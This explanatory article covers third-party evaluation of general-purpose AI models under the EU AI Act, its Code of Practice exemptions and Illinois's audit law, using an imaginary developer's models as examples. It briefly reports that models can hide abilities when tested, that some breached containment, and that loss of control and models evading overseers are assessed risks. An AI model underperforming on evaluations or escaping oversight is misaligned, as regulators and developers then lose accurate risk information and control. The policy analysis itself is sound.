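# Third-party evaluation markets for general-purpose AI models

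## What counts as third-party evaluation of a general-purpose AI model

Third-party evaluation of a general-purpose AI model is testing by an organisation other than the model's developer. The tests measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do despite its safeguards. Much of the work concerns severe dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and models that escape their operators' control. Non-profit research groups, commercial laboratories, university teams and government institutes do this testing. Before 2025, they did it almost entirely at developers' invitation. Laws in the European Union and elsewhere now require or encourage it, public bodies pay for some of it, and a market has formed to meet the demand.

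### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Most of the legal vocabulary comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The definition applies whether the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market) sells the model or gives it away. It excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not yet reached the market. The model is also distinct from the products built on it. A chatbot adds filters, memory and search tools to a model, so an evaluator who tests only the chatbot may learn little about the model itself.

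Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rely on training computation and type of output. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text, audio, images or video. A model above that threshold can still fall outside the definition. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which is excluded however much computation its training took. A song generator that needs the user to write the lyrics is also excluded. Models that a company keeps for its own use are harder to classify. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that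 the EU AI Act may cover them even if the public never gets access.

The Act's heavier duties, and the demand for outside testing that comes with them, apply only to models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread through the products that contain the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists easier development of chemical or biological weapons, unintended problems in controlling autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. Because the definition is relative to the most advanced models, harmful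 spam that a five-year-old model could write just as well is not, on a strict reading, a systemic risk.

Nobody can read high-impact capabilities off a model at a glance, so the law uses a proxy. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model whose training took more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives the figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

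Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, nearly four times the threshold.

A provider may contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. This power is useful because, as the Commission accepted in its 2024 document, smaller models may pose systemic risks through wide reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

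The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety part assumed that these rules would cover "only about 5-15 providers". They warned that the 10^25 threshold, which applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon cover hundreds. They urged the Commission to raise it, to add measures other than computing power, or to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

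The chairs counted providers, while most of the published figures count models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, had identified 33 public models at or above the threshold and 22 more that it could not confidently rule out. (Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own check.) Those 33 models came from twelve developers, not all of them active in Europe, so the chairs' assumption was about right at the time, but it may not stay right. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission had still not committed to an update.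 Contests and designations can correct a bad threshold case by case, which is workable for a dozen companies but slow for many more. The number of providers also matters to evaluators, because ten customers can each dictate terms to a small laboratory, whereas a hundred would want cheaper and more routine tests.

### First, second and third parties

Industries that test boilers, toys and electrical goods settled the vocabulary of testing long before AI. When a developer's own staff test its AI model, that is first-party testing. When a hospital group that wants to buy access tries the model on its own paperwork, that is second-party testing, because the hospital group has a user's interest in the result. A laboratory with no stake in the developer and no user's interest in the model does third-party testing. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) likewise considers a testing laboratory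 independent if it has no interest in the organisation that supplies the object and no user's interest in the object itself. ANSI considers third-party testing appropriate where, among other things, the risks of non-compliance are high or a regulation requires it.

Some cases are harder to classify. A cloud company that owns shares in Castell is a separate organisation, but it has an interest in Heron's success, and a rival developer has an interest in its failure, so neither is a third party in ANSI's sense. A laboratory that takes a fee from Castell usually still counts as a third party, because it earns the fee whatever it finds. However, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a laboratory that needs repeat business from the companies it tests has a motive to please them.

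A laboratory that runs a script Castell wrote and reports the score is outside the company, but it isn't independent, because it has decided nothing about the evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the computers and model access. It adds two practical requirements, the ability to run and repeat the tests and the means to keep doing so over time. Its leading example is a joint exercise of government institutes in 2025, in which Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Kenya's institute built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. No record shows Kenya running a model,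 so it is unclear whether it could have repeated the evaluation alone.

"External evaluator" is best used as the broad term for any organisation outside the provider that conducts model evaluations. Calling an evaluator "independent" is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

### Evaluation, audit, verification, certification and accreditation

These five words describe different jobs, though writers on AI policy often use them interchangeably. Heron can go through four of the five.

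Adan and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean the empirical assessment of a model's capabilities, safety properties and risks. For example, a laboratory gives Heron two hundred problems in troubleshooting virology experiments and finds that it solves 40 percent. This evaluation measures performance without setting a pass mark, and Castell might reasonably respond by releasing the model, adding safeguards or holding the model back.

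An audit compares Castell's conduct with a standard. Suppose Castell's published policy requires it to test every model for biological risk before release and a named executive to sign off on the result. An auditor reads the records, interviews staff, may rerun some tests, and concludes whether Castell followed its policy. If the policy is weak, Castell could follow it fully and receive a clean audit even if Heron is alarming.

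Verification is narrower and checks a particular claim. If Castell states that Heron refuses 99 percent of a fixed set of dangerous requests, a verifier obtains the set, runs it on Heron and checks whether the figure is correct. The current edition of the international vocabulary for such work, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), is the first to define verification, impartiality and independence. American bills use the word "verification" much more broadly. Their "independent verification organisations" are private, government-approved bodies that may check models, systems or whole developers.

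ANSI's *Conformity Assessment* defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process, service or person conforms to specified requirements. This is a problem for Heron because someone must first specify those requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested a European standard for general-purpose models. The Commission points providers to the Code of Practice instead, but only a harmonised standard, which the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gives a company the legal presumption that it complies. A laboratory could still certify Heron against a private standard, but the certificate's value would depend on the quality of that standard.

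Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that an evaluator is competent. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the term applies only to bodies that do the assessing, so the laboratory can be accredited but Heron cannot. Calling a model "accredited" is therefore a mistake. Accreditation also doesn't guarantee that each of a laboratory's reports will be good.

### The roles in the market

The market is easier to follow as a set of roles than as a list of organisations, because one organisation can fill several.

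Castell is the developer under test. It holds the model, so it also controls what an evaluator can see. Castell, a government or a charitable foundation may pay for the evaluation. The evaluator designs the test, runs it and interprets the result, although different organisations may do these tasks, as in the Kenyan case. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements for the design work alone. A government institute that builds its own tests can use classified information and answers to the public, but it needs a large budget. Joint work with contractors brings in specialists but requires coordination. Grants to outside groups encourage variety but give the funder less control over quality. Companies that build their own tests know the model best but have the most obvious conflict of interest. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that a public body could negotiate model access on the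 evaluators' behalf, so that evaluators need not seek the favour of a company they are about to test.

Another role is approving evaluators, which can be done by an accreditation body or by a government that designates them under a particular law. This role is largely unfilled for general-purpose models in the EU. The AI Act provides for approved assessors, called notified bodies, but defines their work in terms of high-risk AI systems, such as safety components of products.

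The chain ends with those who rely on the result, in Europe above all the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. By November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, including questions from the scientific panel, about incidents in which models breached containment. Customers, insurers and the public also rely on test results but have none of these powers.

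The buyer of a third-party evaluation is often the model's developer, who, unlike buyers in most markets, may care less about the quality of the work than about speed, price and a favorable result. The people who need the result to be accurate are not party to the contract.

### Why quality is hard to judge

Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after using it, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. A model evaluation fits this description closely, especially when it finds no problems.

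If a laboratory reports that a model gave no useful help with a dangerous task, the model may be unable to help, or the laboratory may not have tried hard enough. Drawing out a model's full ability, called elicitation, takes skilled prompting, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. One evaluator might ask each question once and record a success rate of 10 percent, while another might allow tools and retries and record 40 percent. Both figures would be true. Models can also underperform on tests. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which language models hid specific abilities when prompted or trained to do so.

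A little arithmetic shows how much depends on what the reader cannot see. Let p be the probability, before testing, that Heron has the dangerous ability, and let d be the probability that the test detects it if it is there. Assuming no false alarms, the probability that Heron has the ability despite a clean report is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 20 percent and a thorough test that detects the ability nine times in ten finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 2 percent. If the test is superficial and detects the ability only three times in ten, the probability falls to about 15 percent. The two reports may be identical, and they seldom include the detection rate, d.

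Positive findings are much easier to trust than negative ones. If the laboratory has found a prompt that defeats Heron's safeguards, anyone with access can try it. Negative findings are hard to check against later events, because catastrophes are rare and a year without one is likely whether the evaluation was good or bad.

Readers outside the contract are in an even worse position. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, observes that a provider's judgements about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing shape a model's safety profile, yet nothing compels providers to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would help readers ask better questions, but it would not show whether the testers were competent. To assess that,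 Thurnherr and colleagues rely on documentation of how a test was developed, adherence to recognised practice, and replication by other researchers. They also suggest that public bodies, before relying on someone else's test, ask whether they would notice if it did not work, and how long that would take.

### Voluntary testing before 2025

Outside testing began as voluntary cooperation between organisations. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which later became the evaluator METR, test whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. The team found them ineffective at this, but it could not fine-tune them and did not have the final version. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that their models would undergo internal and external security testing before release. That November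 the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park and set up the institute now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States announced a counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The companies chose their own thresholds and evaluators, and faced embarrassment but no penalty if they broke their commitments. The EU's Code of Practice adopts much of this design. Its signatories must write a framework with defined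 tiers of systemic risk, notify the AI Office of it, and confirm it at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code also commits signatories to outside evaluation, with exceptions.

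## When EU law requires an outside evaluation

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them but doesn't specify who must do the testing. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can choose not to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act, so the difference between the Act and the Code is smaller than it appears. The difference does affect what the Commission can punish and how much a provider can dispute.

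### From Article 55 to Appendix 3.5

The legal chain starts with Article 55 of the Act, which lists extra duties for providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Article 55*, gives the wording of the two relevant duties, neither of which mentions an outside evaluator. Paragraph 1(a) requires model evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Paragraph 1(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use.

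The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets out a procedure for complying with these two paragraphs. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Each analysis must include model evaluations, which signatories conduct under the rules in Appendix 3 of the chapter.

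Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations", unless one of two exemptions applies. The outside work therefore cannot replace the company's own. The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so the developer of one new frontier model may need several evaluators. A laboratory of virologists, for example, can cover the biological part of the CBRN risk but has little to offer on manipulation. The developer must also give evaluators adequate access and time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations.

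The duty can recur, because a signatory must do another full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. It must also complete an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will follow within a month, and it need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Lighter tests during training do not require outside evaluators, because they need not meet Appendix 3. For a company that launches a new top model every few months, most of the outside work will probably come before launches.

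The AI Office learns about all this from a Model Report, which the signatory normally supplies by the time it releases the model. The signatory must include any available reports from outside evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators. If no outsider took part, it must justify its use of an exemption. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first provides a shorter interim report. The interim report must cover whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release, but it need not justify their absence. The AI Office could therefore learn at release that no outsider had tested a model, but not learn the reason until up to three weeks later.

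After release, a separate commitment requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, again with an exception for similarly safe or safer models. This does not guarantee that anyone will test the models, and a signatory cannot use it as a substitute for evaluation before launch.

### Whether the Act itself requires outsiders

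People sometimes argue that EU law makes outside evaluation mandatory because the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, the Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply, and the Code includes external evaluators.

The Commission's confirmation that one method is adequate does not rule out others, and Article 55(2) expressly leaves room for them. Recital 114, in the preamble, supports this reading by describing adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not create duties. Even if this one did, the word "or" would let a provider use its own staff.

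A better argument relies on the phrase "state of the art" in Article 55. If every leading developer came to use outside specialists to test for biological risk, a company that relied on its own staff would find it harder to show that its evaluation reflected the state of the art. This argument has some force, although the phrase describes protocols and tools, and an in-house team can use the best of both. The phrase "as appropriate" in the recital could also count against a provider, since internal testing alone may not be appropriate for a very dangerous model. But these arguments concern what is adequate in a particular case and don't establish a general rule that outsiders must test every model.

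A signatory has therefore committed to outside evaluation, subject to the exemptions. A non-signatory must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and it may try to do so without outside evaluators. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. If Castell, an imaginary developer, stayed out of the Code and tested its model Heron only in-house, it would have to explain why its results deserve the same confidence as an outside evaluation's. It might point to a testing team that reports directly to the board, published test data that others can rerun, or an unusually wide safety margin. The Commission has not published a decision on the point, so it is unknown whether any of this would be enough.

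The Code may also be temporary, because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published. That standard may or may not keep the Code's provisions on outside evaluators.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta has not signed. The list is slightly shorter than the initial one, for which Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories.

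The number of signatories is a poor guide to demand for evaluators. The safety chapter binds only those whose models carry systemic risk, and many signatories, such as the German start-up Aleph Alpha and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not known for frontier models. The companies that have not signed may matter more. TechInformed noted in 2025 that no Chinese company had signed, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still not on the list in September 2026, although Chinese developers make the strongest models with downloadable weights. If their models carry systemic risk and are on the EU market, Article 55 applies to them in full, but they have not committed to using outside evaluators.

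Companies have practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. Those that decline will miss out on the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing can also shape how a company presents its work. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency practices match the Code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026).

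### Similarly safe or safer models

A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it already understands. Appendix 2 of the safety chapter sets the conditions, starting with those for the older model, which the Code calls the safe reference model.

The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a signatory counts as knowing enough about its own models, but about another company's model only if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks unacceptable.

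The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. On light benchmarks of both general ability and the specific danger, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and nothing else suggests that it has risen.

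Where information is poor or measurements are noisy, the signatory must leave a sufficiently wide safety margin.

For example, Castell has put Heron through the full process, including outside tests, and now wants to release Heron Mini, a smaller, cheaper and slightly weaker version. Mini scores below Heron on every benchmark, Castell offers it through the same interface with the same filters, and nobody has found a new route to harm. Castell can release Mini without new outside evaluations, but it must explain in the Model Report how both models meet the conditions.

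Small changes to the facts can reverse this result. If Mini scores clearly higher than Heron on virology troubleshooting and lower on everything else, Castell may lose the exemption for CBRN and keep it for the other risks. If Castell publishes Mini's parameters for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards, which they could not do with Heron. That is a materially different scenario, so Mini may need outside evaluation even though it is the weaker model.

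The exemption has two gaps. First, a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it, so a company can justify one untested model by comparing it with another. This matters more for companies some way behind the frontier, because new frontier models are well ahead of anything from mid-2025. Second, small increases can add up across releases. If Castell treats a rise of one benchmark point as negligible and compares each release with the one before, the score could be five points higher after five releases. The duty to leave a safety margin should prevent this. A careful company would also keep comparing new releases with the last model that outsiders tested, but the Code does not expressly require that.

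If the reference model loses its status, for example because it turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime unless its risks prove unacceptable.

### When nobody qualified is available

The other exemption lets a signatory go ahead without outside evaluators if it cannot appoint adequately qualified ones "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The Code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

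The Code does not define "early". A call takes four weeks and a typical evaluation another four, so a company that opens its call a month before launch leaves no time for the tests, even if good evaluators apply. On a sensible reading, the search should begin at least two months before release, and earlier if applicants need security checks. The Code also does not address price. If an evaluator answers the call but asks for twice what the company wants to pay, the company might claim that it "failed" to appoint anyone, but that would be hard to defend.

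Suppose Castell has a new frontier model, Kestrel, with no comparable predecessor. Three months before launch, Castell publishes a call for evaluators of loss-of-control risk, with reasonable terms, and no qualified evaluator responds. Castell may use the exemption for that risk. If it receives good applications for cyber and CBRN testing, it must still appoint evaluators for those.

It must also change how it reads its own results. Suppose that, before any testing, Castell puts the probability that Kestrel has some dangerous ability at 20 percent, and that its own tests would detect the ability seven times in ten. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 7 percent, by the same arithmetic as for a clean report on Heron. If an outside team with the same detection rate also finds nothing, and the two teams do not share the same blind spots, the probability falls to about 2 percent.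 Without that team Castell is left with a risk more than three times as high. It could respond with stronger safeguards, a limited release to vetted customers, or a stricter threshold for what it considers acceptable. Simply noting in the Model Report that nobody applied would fall short of what the Code asks. (In practice the benefit of an outside test is smaller than this if both teams use the same methods, as teams in a young field often do.)

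The exemption is sensible in principle, because if nobody could follow the rule, companies would either stop releasing models or ignore it. But it gives a company some reason to search badly for an evaluator, since a call with low fees, a short deadline and burdensome confidentiality terms might well go unanswered. The AI Office can ask how the company advertised the call and whom it approached. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help.

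### Models used only inside the company

The hardest of these questions is whether Appendix 3.5 applies while a company is using a model internally before release, or at all if the company never releases it. Companies may use some of their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 this way for about six months before its release in 2023.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, reads the Act narrowly and concludes that it regulates only models placed on the EU market. The Code fits this reading fairly well. Signatories promise a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", so the deadline never arrives for a company that keeps its model off the market.

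Andrš's argument that the Act may cover internal models also has support in the text. Article 55(1)(b) extends to risks from a model's development and use, and the Code's glossary counts the signatory's own use as use. Recital 97 of the Act is more helpful because it exempts a company's use of its own model from the duties if that use is purely internal, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. This suggests that some internal uses fall inside the Act.

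If Castell's researchers only run experiments on an unreleased model, Osprey, the Act's research exclusion applies and no outside evaluation is required. If Castell uses Osprey to answer paying customers' support requests, the model is arguably essential to a service, and the case for the exclusion looks weak. The case is harder if Castell uses Osprey to write code and run experiments for its next public model. Castell would call this development, while a critic would say that the product depends on Osprey. The Code does not settle the question. It requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, including before release, but does not require outsiders to take part in them. This gap matters because a model could escape its operators' control before release.

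### How the clause took shape

Three public drafts preceded the final text of July 2025. The first, in November 2024, called for independent expert assessment throughout a model's life, but only "as appropriate", much like the recital. By the third draft, in March 2025, this had become a commitment to obtain independent external risk assessments before release, with an exception for models similar to ones already judged safe. The final text is narrower in one respect, because outsiders conduct only the model evaluations and the company does the wider risk assessment itself.

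Industry objected throughout the drafting of the code. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, complained that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. Google also criticised the plans for third-party testing. Part of the dispute was legal. The Act mentions outside testing only in a recital, as one option, so companies could reasonably argue that a code meant to explain the Act was adding to it.

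The drafters kept the commitment but made it easier to meet. A company that cannot find a qualified evaluator may proceed without one, a company whose model adds no risk need not repeat the evaluation, and evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it. These changes do not resolve the legal objection, and the best reply to it is that signing is voluntary. In their closing statement, the chairs of the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but still judged the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

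Companies' decisions on whether to sign the Code suggest that outside evaluation was not the main obstacle. Meta refused the whole Code, saying it restricts innovation, as Kroet reported. But xAI, which criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach" according to TechInformed, accepted the one chapter that contains the commitment to use outside evaluators. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi noted.

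### Fines and the first information requests

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information properly, fails to carry out a measure the Commission requested, or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit is higher for providers with more than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30 percent of its turnover, although any fine must be proportionate.

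Breaking the Code is not on the list of grounds for a fine, so the Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for skipping an outside evaluation without a valid exemption. It would have to show that the company's evaluation or risk assessment fell short of Article 55, and the breach of the Code would be useful evidence. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This probably helps companies that kept their commitments, but the text does not specify the size of any reduction. Before it decides, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

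A company can also be fined separately for giving false or incomplete answers, including about whether it qualifies for an exemption. If it claims to have searched honestly for evaluators, it can be asked for proof, and it could be fined for a misleading reply even if Article 55 did not require the evaluation.

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of models with systemic risk before the regulator, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that these providers received additional questions on Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission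 wanted to know how much access developers give external evaluators and how they handle outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked how companies protect their models from theft and monitor them after release.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models, and said that others received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the total at dozens of companies, but that total may include companies that were not asked about outside evaluation. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright, a duty that also applies to many developers of less advanced models. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

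The Commission can also go beyond fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists restrictions on a model's availability among the new powers. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a large developer, losing the European market could cost more than the maximum fine.

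In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same issue covers an open letter in which three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The exemptions from outside evaluation illustrate the problem, because a company that wants one is the first to judge whether it qualifies.

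## Which laws outside the EU require audits of AI developers

Illinois is the first US state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Most other measures outside the EU do not require this, though commentators often discuss them all as third-party audits. Together, these laws and commitments take four forms: a duty to undergo an audit, a duty to disclose whether outsiders tested a model, a legal benefit for companies that choose verification, and a voluntary promise. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what happens to a company that hires no outside evaluator.

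| Instrument | Device | Consequence of hiring no outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Senate Bill (SB) 315 | Duty to undergo an audit | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 53 | Duty to disclose | The company must disclose that no outsider took part |
| New York RAISE Act | Duty to disclose | The company must disclose that no outsider took part |
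| Connecticut House Bill (HB) 5222 | Legal benefit | The company gets no help from the scheme in court |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | A signatory breaks its word, but faces no penalty under the Accord |

### Who needs an auditor in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill caused little controversy in Illinois, where it had sponsors from both parties and the votes were 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, 2026, *IL SB0315*). Six months after the president warned states not to regulate AI, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that other states were also pressing ahead.

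The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and Llama 3.1 falls between the two.

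The revenue test exempts small companies from the audit duty, however dangerous their models may be. If Castell, the imaginary developer, trains a model above the threshold but has revenue of only $300 million, it must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it needs no auditor. If a parent company with $400 million in revenue controls Castell, the two companies' revenues count together and Castell needs an auditor. The revenue of a minority investor without control would not count. If Castell instead grows past $500 million on its own during 2028, it first qualifies on 1 January 2029, and the audit duty begins 90 days later.

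### What the auditor checks

Summaries of the Act disagree about what the auditor examines. DLA Piper (2026) describes a requirement for audits of AI models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe audits for "catastrophic risk assessments". The enacted text requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which governs how developers manage and report catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore checks the company's conduct and need not run a model at all. (Kalkar and colleagues may have had another clause in mind, on equivalent federal laws, which does mention audits of risk assessments.)

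The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition does not list harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU's Code must always assess.

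Section 10 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft and uses third parties to assess risks. The developer must review the framework every year, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

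Castell might commit in its framework to hold back any model that solves more than 60 percent of a set of virology problems, then release its model Heron, which solves 70 percent. The auditor would have to report a material deviation, explain it and, where possible, recommend improvements. If Castell had set the limit at 80 percent, the auditor would have no deviation to report, although Heron would be just as dangerous. A framework under which Castell's own staff do all the testing might also pass, because the Act requires only that the company describe its approach to using third parties.

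The ban on false statements could lead the auditor to test the model itself. If Castell announces that Heron gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor has to consider whether the announcement was materially false, and a new test would be good evidence. But the Act excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. An auditor can usually settle that by reading Castell's test records and interviewing its staff, so most audits will probably involve little new testing.

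The Illinois audit covers companies' internal use of their models, which outside evaluation under the EU's Code may miss. Companies' frameworks must address the risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. If Castell only uses its model Osprey in-house, the Illinois auditor should at least find out whether Castell assessed the risks as it promised in its framework.

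### Competence and financial interest

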